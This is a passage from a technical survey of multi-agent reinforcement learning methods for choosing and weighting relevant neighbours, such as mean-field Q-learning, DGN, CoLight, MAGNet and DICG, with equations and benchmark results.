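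If an agent's neighbours are all the agents within a fixed radius, their number depends heavily on how crowded the space is. When agents are spread evenly over a plane, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number of neighbours. Choosing the $k$ nearest agents keeps the number constant, but the links can be one-way. For example, if three robots stand on a line at 0, 4 and 5 metres and each considers only its nearest peer, the robot at 0 considers the robot at 4, but the robot at 4 considers the robot at 5.

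A task can also use separate rules for seeing and for communicating. *pytorch DGN*, a code release for a method described below, includes a survival game in which 100 agents look for food on a grid. Each agent sees only the 3-by-3 square around it but can communicate with agents in the surrounding 7-by-7 square. A neighbour three cells away sees one cell further, so an agent can learn about food four cells away from one round of messages.

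All four rules use position or wiring as a stand-in for relevance, and they fail when a distant agent decides the outcome. In robot football, a defender that considers only the three nearest players can miss a striker on the far side of the pitch who is about to receive the ball. Raising $k$ until the striker is included also brings in every closer player.

### Mean-field reinforcement learning

Even a short list of neighbours has many joint actions. Eight neighbours and the agent itself, with five actions each, have $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this number in two steps. They first assume that an agent's Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, each involving the agent and one neighbour:

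$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$$

A table of pairwise values needs only 25 entries per state. However, no term involves two neighbours at once, so the sum cannot represent, for example, a bonus that the agent gets only if two particular neighbours attack together.

The second step replaces the neighbours with their average. Each action $a_j$ is a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest, so the mean action $\bar a_i$ holds the share of neighbours that chose each action. If three of four neighbours go left and one goes right, it is $(0.75, 0.25)$. The Q-function becomes

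$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)\approx Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i), \qquad \bar a_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}a_j$$

and an agent with any number of neighbours faces a single imaginary opponent.

To justify the replacement, Yang and colleagues write each neighbour's action as the mean plus a deviation, $a_j=\bar a_i+\delta_j$, and expand the pairwise function around the mean. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel exactly and only second-order terms remain:

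$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)=Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\frac{1}{2|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\delta_j^\top H_j\,\delta_j$$

Here $H_j$ is a matrix of second derivatives. If a constant $M$ limits how fast the function's gradient can change, each term in the sum lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, so the total error is at most $M$. Yang and colleagues expect the terms to largely cancel when the neighbours are alike.

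With a finite set of actions, this second step doesn't have to lose anything. A pairwise table is linear in $a_j$, because the vector picks out one entry, so the average of the table's values over the neighbours equals its value at their average action. The loss comes from the first step, which applies the same pairwise function to every neighbour regardless of its identity or position.

In one of their examples, nine agents on a 3-by-3 grid, whose opposite edges join up, each choose up or down. An agent's reward is $c-2$, where $c$ is the number of its four neighbours that made the same choice, so averaging the neighbours' choices loses nothing the agent needs to predict its reward. If its estimate for agreeing with all four is 0.82 and the learning rate is 0.1, one update moves the estimate to $0.82+0.1\times(2-0.82)\approx 0.94$. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, 2.

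Each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' average action, which depends on their choices. To break this circularity, the algorithm has each agent respond to the previous mean action, then computes a new mean from the responses. Yang and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that the game at every step of training has a particular kind of equilibrium. They call this assumption a strong constraint but found that learning converged in practice without it.

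They tested the method with up to 1,000 agents in a game called Gaussian Squeeze. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends on the total $x$:

$$G(x)=x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$$

With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000, only the two mean-field methods learned, while four others failed, including a variant of MADDPG. The 100-agent test is very easy, because the best total is about 445 and random choices already give an average total of 450. With 500 agents, random choices total about 2,250, where the reward is practically zero, so the agents have to learn to lower the total with almost no signal. The game also favours mean-field methods, because the reward depends only on the total, which an agent can work out from the average and the size of the team.

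### Battle on MAgent

A harder test was Battle, a game on *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), a platform built for very large populations. Most earlier platforms could handle at most dozens of agents, but MAgent, a grid world, can hold up to a million on one server with a graphics processor. This is partly because the agents share a network and differ only in a learned identity code. Each agent has a detailed view of its surroundings and, optionally, global information. It can move, turn or attack.

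In Battle, two armies try to destroy each other. Yang and colleagues used 64 agents per side. An agent gained 5 points for a kill and 0.2 for hitting an enemy. It lost 0.1 for being hit or killed, 0.1 for attacking an empty cell, and 0.005 for each move. Each method trained by playing 2,000 rounds against itself, and the trained armies then fought 2,000 rounds against each other.

Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, and the ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents per side. But independent Q-learning, which ignores the other agents' actions, did far better than the mean-field actor-critic, which trains a policy with a critic. The choice of learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as knowing the neighbours' average action. Yang and colleagues suspect that Q-learning benefits from reusing shuffled past experience, which makes learning more stable.

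### What an average hides

Suppose an agent must decide whether to attack a strong enemy. Two of its teammates, A and B, are next to that enemy, and two others, C and D, are next to a different one. Attacking is worth 5 points if A and B attack too, and −2 if they retreat. Retreating is worth 0.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean action (attack, retreat) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood 1 | Attack | Attack | Retreat | Retreat | (0.5, 0.5) | Attack |
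| Neighbourhood 2 | Retreat | Retreat | Attack | Attack | (0.5, 0.5) | Retreat |

A mean-field agent gets the same input in both cases. If the cases are equally common, it learns that attacking is worth $(5-2)/2=1.5$ on average, so it always attacks. An agent that could tell the cases apart would attack only in the first and average 2.5. The Q-function also takes the state as input, which can show where the teammates are, but the average action doesn't show which teammate took which action.

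Unequal weights solve this problem. If A and B each get a weight of 0.45 and C and D each get 0.05, the weighted share of attackers is 0.9 in the first neighbourhood and 0.1 in the second.

An average also doesn't show how many teammates are attacking. One attacker out of two teammates and five out of ten both give 0.5, which is a serious problem if the enemy takes six hits to kill. Attention weights sum to 1, so attention alone has the same weakness.

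### Graph convolution with attention

*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018) presents DGN, a method that keeps the neighbourhood small but uses attention to distinguish between its members. Neighbours exchange information about what they observe, whereas mean-field agents use one another's actions. Each agent has three neighbours in the experiments. Jiang and Lu, who also developed ATOC, say in published notes on the code that this fixed number came from their software and that the method can handle neighbourhoods of any size.

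A network first encodes each agent's observation as a vector $h_i$, and the vectors of all $N$ agents form the rows of a matrix $F$. Each agent then has its own adjacency matrix $C_i$, which has one row for the agent and one for each neighbour. Every row contains a single 1, in the column of the agent it stands for. With five agents, if agent 2's neighbours are agents 4 and 5, its matrix is

$$C_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

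and the product $C_2F$ contains the vectors of agents 2, 4 and 5. When the agents move, the matrices change but the network's learned weights do not.

Each layer applies multi-head attention to these vectors, with the agent itself among the candidates:

$$h_i'=\sigma\left(\Big\Vert_{m=1}^{8}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i\cup\{i\}}\alpha_{ij}^m\,W_V^m h_j\right)$$

The double bar concatenates the outputs of the eight heads, and $\sigma$ is a one-layer network. The order of the neighbours does not affect the result, so the agents don't need to be numbered.

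DGN stacks two such layers, so an agent receives information from agents up to two hops away. If each agent has three neighbours, this information comes from at most $3+9=12$ other agents, although each agent still communicates only with its own neighbours. The Q-network receives the encoding of the agent's own observation and the outputs of both layers, which carry information from one and two hops away.

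All agents share the same network. Jiang and Lu explain that if agents encoded their observations differently, attention could hardly learn how the agents relate to each other, especially when the neighbours keep changing.

### Keeping the graph and the attention steady

Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over a sample of past experience:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\big(y_i-Q(O_i,a_i)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_i^m\,\|\,\alpha_i'^m\big)\right]$$

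$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(O_i',a')$$

$O_i$ contains the observations of the agents within two hops of $i$, $O_i'$ contains the observations at the next time step, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The first part is the usual Q-learning error.

The matrices $C_i$ would normally change between the two time steps. If agent 1's neighbours change from agents 2 and 3 to agents 2 and 4, the target $y_1$ could jump just because agent 4's observation has replaced agent 3's. DGN therefore keeps the graph fixed across the two steps when it computes the loss, so $O_1'$ contains agent 3's next observation. The target may then include neighbours the agent no longer has, but it is more stable. In the battle game described below, training converged faster with the fixed graph. Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison without the second part of the loss, which needs a fixed graph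 anyway.

That second part keeps the attention weights steady. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha\,\|\,\alpha')=\sum_j\alpha_j\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_j'}$$

Suppose an agent's weights on itself and two neighbours are $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$. If they shift to $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ at the next step, the divergence is 0.03. If they shift to $(0.1,0.2,0.7)$ instead, it is 1.17. Jiang and colleagues multiply the divergence by $\lambda=0.03$ and apply it only to the upper layer, which they expect to represent more abstract and stable relations. This is meant to encourage agents to keep cooperating with the same partners for a while instead of switching at every step.

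### Battle, jungle and routing

Jiang and colleagues compared DGN with three other methods, all with shared parameters and networks of similar size. DQN is independent Q-learning with a neural network, and CommNet averages messages from the whole team. Mean-field Q-learning, like DGN, used three neighbours.

Two of the tasks ran on MAgent, on a 30-by-30 grid where each agent sees the 11-by-11 square around it. In the paper's version of the battle game, 20 agents fight 12 enemies that can move further and attack in more directions. Killing an enemy takes six hits, so the agents do best if several of them attack the same one. A new fighter replaces each one that dies. The table shows results from 30 test games of 300 steps each, and includes two reduced versions of DGN. DGN-R omits the loss that keeps attention steady, and DGN-M also replaces attention with a plain average.

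| Method | Mean reward | Kills | Deaths | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.91 | 220 | 97 | 2.27 |
| DGN-R | 0.84 | 208 | 101 | 2.06 |
| DGN-M | 0.50 | 121 | 84 | 1.44 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 0.70 | 193 | 92 | 2.09 |
| CommNet | 0.03 | 7 | 27 | 0.26 |
| DQN | −0.03 | 2 | 74 | 0.03 |

DGN's agents learned to surround single enemies and to attack groups from an open side. CommNet's agents mostly ran away or huddled together, which explains why so few of them died.

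Removing the steadiness loss reduced kills by only 5%, but also removing attention reduced them by another 42%. In MAAC's Cooperative Navigation results, by contrast, equal weights worked almost as well as attention. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent in battle needs to know which enemy its teammates are attacking, and a plain average obscures this. DGN-M also did worse than mean-field Q-learning, so exchanging observations isn't enough on its own to beat knowing the neighbours' average action. DGN itself made only 14% more kills than mean-field Q-learning.

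The gap between DGN-M and CommNet is much larger, at 121 kills to 7, although both average what they receive. This suggests that limiting the neighbourhood helped a great deal, but the networks also differ in other ways, such as DGN-M's use of every layer's output. In a separate comparison, DGN also beat ATOC and TarMAC.

The jungle game gives 20 agents a temptation to harm each other. An agent gets 1 point for eating from one of 12 food sources and 2 for attacking another agent, which loses 4, so every attack costs the team 2 points overall. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* has these results for 30 test games of 120 steps:

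| Method | Mean reward | Attacks between agents |
|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 0.62 | 2.74 |
| CommNet | 0.30 | 5.44 |
| DQN | 0.24 | 7.35 |

Attention again beat a plain average, but the steadiness loss made little difference. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that agents seldom move once they are sharing food, so they have less need for consistent partners. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours in this game. Performance improved from one neighbour to three, but with four it fell back to the level seen with one. They take this as a sign that considering more agents can hurt performance. With only three training runs per setting, the best number is uncertain, but a designer who fixes $k$ in advance needs to test several values.

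In the routing task, the agents are data packets travelling through a network of 20 routers, each with cables to three others. A packet observes its own size and destination, the cables at its current router, and packets on neighbouring cables and routers, and it chooses which router to go to next. If the packets on a cable would exceed its capacity, some have to wait. Jiang and colleagues trained every method with 20 packets and then tested it with more, without retraining. They also tested a fixed rule in which every packet takes the shortest path and waits if a cable is full. The table shows the average delivery time in steps:

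| Packets | DGN | Shortest-path rule | Mean-field Q-learning | CommNet | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 46.7 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 83.6 |
| 60 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 27.0 | 132.0 |

If cables had unlimited capacity, shortest paths would take 6.3 steps on average. DGN's packets learned to change route when congestion was about to form, and they beat the shortest-path rule with up to 140 packets, seven times as many as in training. Beyond that, the whole network was so full that looking for a detour only added delay.

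### Traffic signals

Traffic lights have natural neighbours, because cars leaving one junction soon arrive at the next. *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) makes each junction an agent. Each agent observes the number of vehicles in each lane and the junction's current phase (the set of movements that have a green light). It then chooses the next phase, and its reward is minus the total length of the queues on the junction's incoming lanes.

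CoLight uses one network for all junctions and takes an attention-weighted sum over each junction's neighbours. If the shared network had one input slot for each direction, it would get conflicting training signals, because the eastern and western neighbours matter most on an east–west main road, while the northern and southern ones matter most on a north–south main road. The weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours and works for junctions with any number of roads. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of junctions.

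Wei and colleagues tested CoLight in simulation on maps of three cities. The largest covered 196 junctions in Manhattan, with traffic reconstructed from taxi trips. They compared two ways of choosing the neighbours, by geographical distance and by the number of hops along the road network. The table shows average travel times in seconds:

| Method | How it uses other junctions | New York (196 junctions) | Hangzhou (16) | Jinan (12) |
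|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneModel | Ignores them | 1,973 | 395 | 729 |
| Neighbor RL | Adds their data in a fixed order | 2,281 | 1,053 | 1,168 |
| GCN | Equal weights | 1,876 | 768 | 626 |
| CoLight, by hops | Attention | 1,493 | 332 | 341 |
| CoLight, by distance | Attention | 1,459 | 297 | 291 |
| MaxPressure | Fixed rule comparing queues before and after the junction | 1,633 | 422 | 361 |

In all three cities, adding neighbours' data in a fixed order gave worse results than ignoring neighbours. CoLight, which uses attention, did much better. Choosing its neighbours by distance instead of by hops cut travel times by a further 2% in New York, 10% in Hangzhou and 15% in Jinan, because a junction one hop away can be far off on real streets. On artificial grids, where all roads are equally long, the two rules pick the same neighbours and performed about equally. In Jinan, independent learners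 with a separate network for each junction had an average travel time of 326 seconds, which was better than CoLight with hops but worse than CoLight with distance.

CoLight worked best with five candidates, counting the junction itself. With more, it had more relations to learn and needed longer training.

Cars also take time to get from one junction to the next, so what a neighbour observes now may matter only later. *DynSTGAT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds each junction's recent history to the attention network.

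In newer tests, CoLight looks less impressive. Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, compared it with more recent methods on seven sets of traffic data from the same three cities. CoLight beat MaxPressure on only four of them. The table shows average travel times in seconds for New York's 196 junctions, with two levels of traffic:

| Method | 10,676 vehicles | 15,862 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
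| CoLight | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| MaxPressure | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 1,025 | – |
| SocialLight | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 748 | 1,039 |

CoordLight still limits each junction to the neighbours directly connected to it by road, at most four. The policy uses attention to weight the neighbours' traffic conditions, and the critic uses it to weight their current actions, much like a mean-field average with unequal weights. CoordLight also describes each junction's own lanes in more detail, with counts of stopped, arriving and departing vehicles and the positions of moving ones.

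Much of the progress since CoLight seems to come from better observations and better learning, with neighbourhoods as small as before. Advanced-CoLight keeps CoLight's attention but gives each junction more information about its traffic, which alone cut travel time by 16%. SocialLight, which has each junction estimate its own contribution to traffic in its neighbourhood, came within 3% of CoordLight at the lower traffic level and 7% at the higher one.

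In *CoSLight*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that adjacent junctions are often the wrong ones to cooperate with. In the morning rush hour, signals near residential areas may need to hold back traffic to prevent jams in a business district many junctions away, and in the evening the pattern reverses. On a simulated 5-by-5 grid, cooperating with junctions one hop away made results worse, while cooperating with those two hops away helped most. On a 4-by-4 grid, distance made little difference.

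CoSLight lets each junction learn to pick five partners from anywhere in the road network. A small neural network scores every junction, draws five according to the scores, and passes the average of their vectors to the policy that controls the lights. It is trained together with that policy on the same reward. Ruan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that use adjacent junctions, but the selection needs up-to-date information from the whole road network, which CoordLight's signals do not need. Zhang and colleagues did not include CoSLight in their comparison, so it remains unclear whether choosing distant partners works better than making good use of adjacent ones.

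## How is a relevance graph learned and used?

So far, every neighbourhood has contained only agents, but objects can matter just as much. In the computer game Pommerman, two teams of two players place bombs on an 11-by-11 grid. Each bomb explodes after ten time steps, so a player near a bomb needs to know about it more urgently than about a teammate. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Graphs* (Malysheva, Sohn and colleagues, 2018) presented MAGNet, a method that learns a relevance graph of agents and objects and passes messages along it. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) revised the method in *MAGNet* and added a second game, in which predators hunt faster prey.

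### A graph of agents and objects

MAGNet's graph is a matrix with one row for each agent and one column for each agent and object. With $|A|$ agents and at most $|O|$ objects, its size is $|A|\times(|A|+|O|)$, so four agents and ten objects need $4\times14=56$ weights. The weight $w_{ij}$ represents how much agent or object $j$ matters to agent $i$'s task, and is 0 if the object isn't currently in the game. Unlike softmax weights, the weights in a row don't have to sum to 1, so a second dangerous bomb doesn't take weight away from the first.

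A neural network produces a new matrix at every time step. Its inputs are the current and two previous states of the playing field, the last two actions and the previous graph. At the start of a game, it gets three copies of the first state, no actions and a random graph. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, process the states. Further layers combine the results with the other inputs and pass them to the graph-generating network. Two final layers then output all the weights at once.

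Malysheva and colleagues tried two designs for the graph-generating network, an ordinary multilayer network and a self-attention network. They used self-attention to pick up patterns over time rather than to weigh an agent's peers against each other, which is how MAAC and TarMAC use attention.

With this design, the network works for only one team size, because its last layer has a separate output for every weight in the graph. It also takes the whole field as input, so an agent that sees only its own surroundings couldn't compute the graph by itself.

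For the first 50,000 training episodes, each game's default agents choose the actions while the graph network learns. A learning policy then replaces the default agents.

### From the graph to an action

Every agent and object in the graph has a type defined by the designer. In Pommerman, the types include ally, enemy, placed bomb and extra bomb. In predator-prey, they are prey, walls and the two teams of predators. Links also have types, such as agent-to-agent or agent-to-object. Each type has its own small networks, so messages from a bomb and a teammate go through different calculations.

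The policy first encodes what it observes about each agent or object $v$ as a vector $\mu_v^0$. It then updates these vectors in rounds:

$$m_{u\to v}^{\tau}=w_{vu}\,f_{c}\big(\mu_u^{\tau}\big),\qquad \mu_v^{\tau+1}=g_{b}\Big(\mu_v^{\tau},\ \sum_u m_{u\to v}^{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the message network for links of type $c$, and $g_b$ is a recurrent network that updates vectors of type $b$. If a bomb has a weight of 0.8 for an agent and a teammate has 0.1, the bomb's message counts eight times as much as an equally large one from the teammate. The formula follows the 2018 version, which takes the weight from the receiver's row. The formula printed in the 2020 version uses the sender's row, which would scale a message by how much the receiver matters to the sender.

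MAGNet worked best with five rounds of message passing in both games. Multiple rounds let an agent learn about a bomb through its teammate, even if the weight between the agent and the bomb is 0. After the last round, another network turns each agent's vector into the mean of a probability distribution over actions. MAGNet trains this policy with a critic.

### What keeps the graph informative?

Malysheva and colleagues give the following loss for the graph network in 2020:

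$$L=\lVert W^{t}-W^{t-1}\rVert_2^2$$

This loss is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights since the previous time step. If one weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the rest stay the same, the loss is 0.09. A graph that never changes has a loss of 0, whatever its weights are. The network could achieve this by copying the previous graph, which is one of its inputs, but the copy would be useless because the first graph of each game is random. The network can also reduce the loss without making the graph steadier. Halving every weight cuts the loss to a quarter, and the message networks can compensate by doubling the size of their messages.

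The network must therefore learn what matters from something else, possibly the reward. The 2020 version includes a variant that trains the graph "only" with the loss of the decision-making stage, which implies that the full method uses both losses. But the decision-making loss can't train the graph in the first phase, when the default agents choose the actions and there is no learning policy to send a training signal back. As printed, the graph's own loss would push the graph towards a constant during those 50,000 episodes. Yet Malysheva and colleagues found that MAGNet did significantly better with this phase than without it.

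The 2018 version has a more convincing answer. Its loss contains a second term:

$$L=\lVert W_t-W_{t-1}\rVert_2^2+\sum_{\xi}\big(w_t(\xi)-s(\xi)\big)^2$$

Here $\xi$ is an event the designer defined in advance, $w_t(\xi)$ is the weight of the link involved, and $s(\xi)$ is the value a hand-written rule assigns to that link. For example, if a bomb kills an agent, the rule assigns a high value to the link between them. Suppose the link had a weight of 15 and the rule assigns 100. The loss for this link, $(w-15)^2+(w-100)^2$, is lowest at 57.5, so the event pulls the weight up sharply. The first term is now useful because it discourages the weight from dropping back as soon as the event is over.

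tegg89, in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Graphs*, the code release for the 2018 version, describes the graph stage as self-supervised prediction and as a supervised regression problem. Regression needs target values, and the event rules supply them.

In 2020 these rules became optional. In Pommerman, killing an opponent set the weight to 100 and picking up a bomb set it to 25. In predator-prey, killing a prey set it to 100 and wounding one set it to 50. MAGNet learned faster and won more often with the rules than without them, but Malysheva and colleagues report that it beat the competing methods either way.

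It is unclear how far the published Pommerman results depend on the hand-written rules. Both versions of the paper have a table of eight Pommerman results, and seven of the eight are identical, including their margins of error, although the 2018 table is for 50,000 episodes of training and the 2020 table is for a million. The simplest explanation is that the 2020 paper reused the earlier figures. If so, they came from agents whose graph was learned from the hand-written rules. The predator-prey results have no earlier version, and the reward is the only stated source of information about relevance in those experiments.

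### Which additions matter most?

The table shows how often MAGNet beat the games' default agents. The simplest version feeds the learned graph into an ordinary network along with the state. The others add self-attention in the graph-generating network, a graph shared by the whole team instead of one per agent, message generation (the message passing described above), or a combination of these. Malysheva and colleagues trained for 600,000 episodes in predator-prey.

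| Self-attention | Shared graph | Message generation | Wins, predator-prey | Wins, Pommerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 25.1% | 32.7% |
| Yes | – | – | 43.3% | 54.5% |
| – | Yes | – | 39.3% | 52.0% |
| – | – | Yes | 41.5% | 45.2% |
| Yes | Yes | – | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Yes | – | Yes | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| – | Yes | Yes | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 74.2% | 76.3% |

Removing message generation from the complete system does the most harm. It lowers performance by 12.9 percentage points in predator-prey and 19.6 in Pommerman, compared with 11.0 and 13.9 for the shared graph and 4.9 and 9.2 for self-attention. But when only one of the three is added, self-attention helps most in both games. Averaged over all combinations, the three contribute similar amounts, at 17 to 20 points each in predator-prey and 13 to 14 in Pommerman.

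Sharing a graph may help teammates divide the work. In the 2018 paper's example, a shared graph linked each of two teammates to a different opponent, while separate graphs gave both opponents the same relevance to both teammates.

All eight versions have a learned graph, so the table doesn't show how much the graph contributes. Measuring that would take a version with the same message passing but equal weights, like the ones Iqbal and Sha tested for MAAC. MAGNet did significantly better than MADDPG and QMIX, a method that trains agents' individual Q-functions by combining them into one for the team. However, neither passes messages between typed agents and objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect either.

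The teams are also very small, with two agents in Pommerman and three predators in the other game. An agent with one or two teammates hardly needs help choosing between them, so the graph is mostly useful here for selecting objects and opponents. In a larger game with 100 agents and 100 objects, the network would have to output 20,000 weights at every step.

### Should the graph have its own loss?

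*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DGN, criticises MAGNet for learning its weights from a predefined loss based on heuristic rules, whereas DGN trains its attention weights directly on the error in its Q-function. It also criticises MAGNet for needing explicit labels for the objects in the environment, which are often unavailable in practice. Both criticisms apply to the 2018 version of MAGNet. The 2020 version no longer requires the rules, but it still needs the labels.

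The advantage of training everything on the reward signal, known as end-to-end training, is that it strengthens a link only if doing so improves the agents' value estimates or actions, whereas a designer's rule might mark a bomb as relevant even when knowing about it wouldn't change what the agent should do. But the reward signal is poor early in training, when the policy is bad and its successes and failures are weak evidence of who matters. Malysheva and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining helps because errors in decision-making may otherwise mislead the graph network.

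The MAGNet paper also tested the graph loss directly, by removing it and training only on the loss of the decision-making stage. Performance fell, which is evidence for a separate loss. But if the loss used was the one printed in the paper, it only keeps the graph's weights steady, as DGN's penalty on changes in attention does. The two methods are therefore more similar than the criticism suggests. In both, a penalty on change helps somewhat once another signal has made the weights informative.

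### Deep implicit coordination graphs

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a graph entirely on the reward. Their method, DICG, starts from the coordination graph but doesn't split the Q-function into local parts or search for the best joint action. Instead it uses attention weights as the links of a graph:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_i^\top W_a e_j)}{\sum_k\exp(e_i^\top W_a e_k)},\qquad H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(M H^{(l)} W_c^{(l)}\big),\qquad \tilde E=H^{(0)}+H^{(2)}$$

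The vector $e_i$ encodes agent $i$'s observation, and these vectors form the rows of $H^{(0)}$. The matrix $W_a$ is learned, and each row of $M$ sums to 1, including the agent's weight on itself. Two rounds of message passing then use the same $M$. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.2 and agent 2 gives agent 3 a weight of 0.5, agent 3's information reaches agent 1 through agent 2 in the second round, with a weight of 0.1. Adding $H^{(0)}$ at the end preserves each agent's own information.

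Every step is differentiable, so the effect of a small change in $W_a$ on the final output can be calculated. Training can therefore use the error in a value estimate to adjust the graph, just as it adjusts the rest of the network. Li and colleagues chose soft links partly because differentiability is hard to maintain with links that are either present or absent.

Like Liu and colleagues' method, DICG can be used in either the policy, where the agents must communicate while they act, or the critic, where it affects only training.

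Li and colleagues first tested DICG with eight predators hunting eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. A capture takes at least two predators and earns 10 points, but a predator that tries alone incurs a penalty. The penalty can cause relative overgeneralisation, in which agents learn to avoid a good joint action because it usually goes badly while their teammates are still exploring. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 and a teammate helps one time in ten. Attempting a capture is then worth $0.1\times10-0.9\times1.5=-0.35$ on average, so a predator learns not to try. As the penalty increased, only DICG reliably and quickly learned the best behaviour. A policy that took all the observations as one long list got positive returns only without a penalty.

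The next tests were battles between small groups of units in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the traffic junctions on which Das and colleagues also tested TarMAC. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | StarCraft, 8 agents | StarCraft, 3 agents | StarCraft, 6 agents | Traffic, up to 5 cars | Up to 10 cars | Up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
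| Own observation only | 65 | 94 | 0 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| All observations in one list | 42 | 0 | 0 | 97.7 | 0 | 0 |
| DICG in the policy | 72 | 96 | 9 | 98.1 | 80.5 | 22.8 |
| DICG in the critic | 87 | 99 | 0 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 82.2 |

The critic version won in four of the six tests, even though its agents exchange no information while acting. The policy version beat the simple list in every test, but with up to 20 cars it did far worse than agents that ignored each other. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of agents and observations. TarMAC did much better on a similar task, so attention in the policy can work with this many cars.

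Li and colleagues also measured the effects of the weights and the message passing separately in the 20-car test, a comparison missing from MAGNet's table. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones reduced the critic version's success rate from 82.2% to 72.0%, only 2.6 points above the rate without DICG. Keeping the learned weights but replacing the message passing with an ordinary network gave 70.3%. On this task, DICG needs both parts, and the learned weights account for most of the gain.

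### A mixed retest

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, also called SACHI, with DICG, DGN and ten other methods in one shared training setup. The method reweights a fully connected graph with attention, much as DICG does, then uses a second attention step, with queries and keys, in each of two rounds of message passing. It also learns the graph end to end. Each agent picks its own action, but the team must pool its observations because they all pass through one shared model before any agent acts.

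The table shows average rewards, where higher is better. MAPPO, which uses no graph, serves as a reference point.

| Task | DICG | DGN | SACHI | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: each of two agents sees only the other's target | −35.0 | −42.0 | −25.4 | −34.6 |
| Speaker-Listener: one agent sees the target, the other moves | −22.5 | −17.8 | −17.2 | −19.4 |
| Crypto: send a message past an eavesdropper | 13.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 7.3 |
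| Adversary: reach a target without revealing it | 36.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 31.8 |
| Disperse: one agent in each zone | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −2.54 |

DICG did much better than MAPPO in Disperse and slightly better in Adversary, but showed no clear benefit in the other three tasks. However, Reference and Speaker-Listener are poor tests of a relevance graph because each agent has only one peer, so the graph can only divide the weight between that peer and the agent itself.

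The comparison between graph methods needs more caution. In the original papers, DGN and DICG both compute weights from the receiver and the sender together, but Gupta and colleagues describe DGN as treating all neighbours equally and DICG as weighing each message by its sender alone. If the retested code followed their descriptions, the results are weak evidence about the original methods. SACHI's own results still show that a graph trained only on the reward signal can work well, at least in small teams.

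### Combining the reward with a penalty

*Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) trains the graph on the reward and adds two penalties to the usual Q-learning error, one on every link and one on the content of the messages. The method, HIBCG, also learns to group the agents from their recent observations, so nobody has to label the groups by hand, as HAMA requires.

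HIBCG represents each link by a random number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and compares it with a default that has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The link's penalty is the KL divergence between the two:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The designer sets a large $\sigma_0$ for links within a group and a small one for links between groups. For example, if $\sigma_0$ is 1 within groups and 0.1 between them, a link with $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=\sigma_0$ has a penalty of 0.125 within a group and 12.5 between groups. A link between groups therefore has to improve the team's value estimates much more to be worth keeping.

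Like MAGNet's printed loss, this penalty is lowest when the graph contains no information, which here means that every link matches its default. But HIBCG simultaneously trains the graph on the Q-learning error, which always counteracts the penalty.

Duan and colleagues tested each component on a StarCraft map with three types of unit and in a MAgent battle with 36 agents. All the versions below build on QMIX:

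| Version | StarCraft win rate | Battle reward |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (QMIX) | 38.6% | 2.19 |
| Penalty on messages only | 75.5% | 1.43 |
| Penalty on links only | 50.2% | 1.87 |
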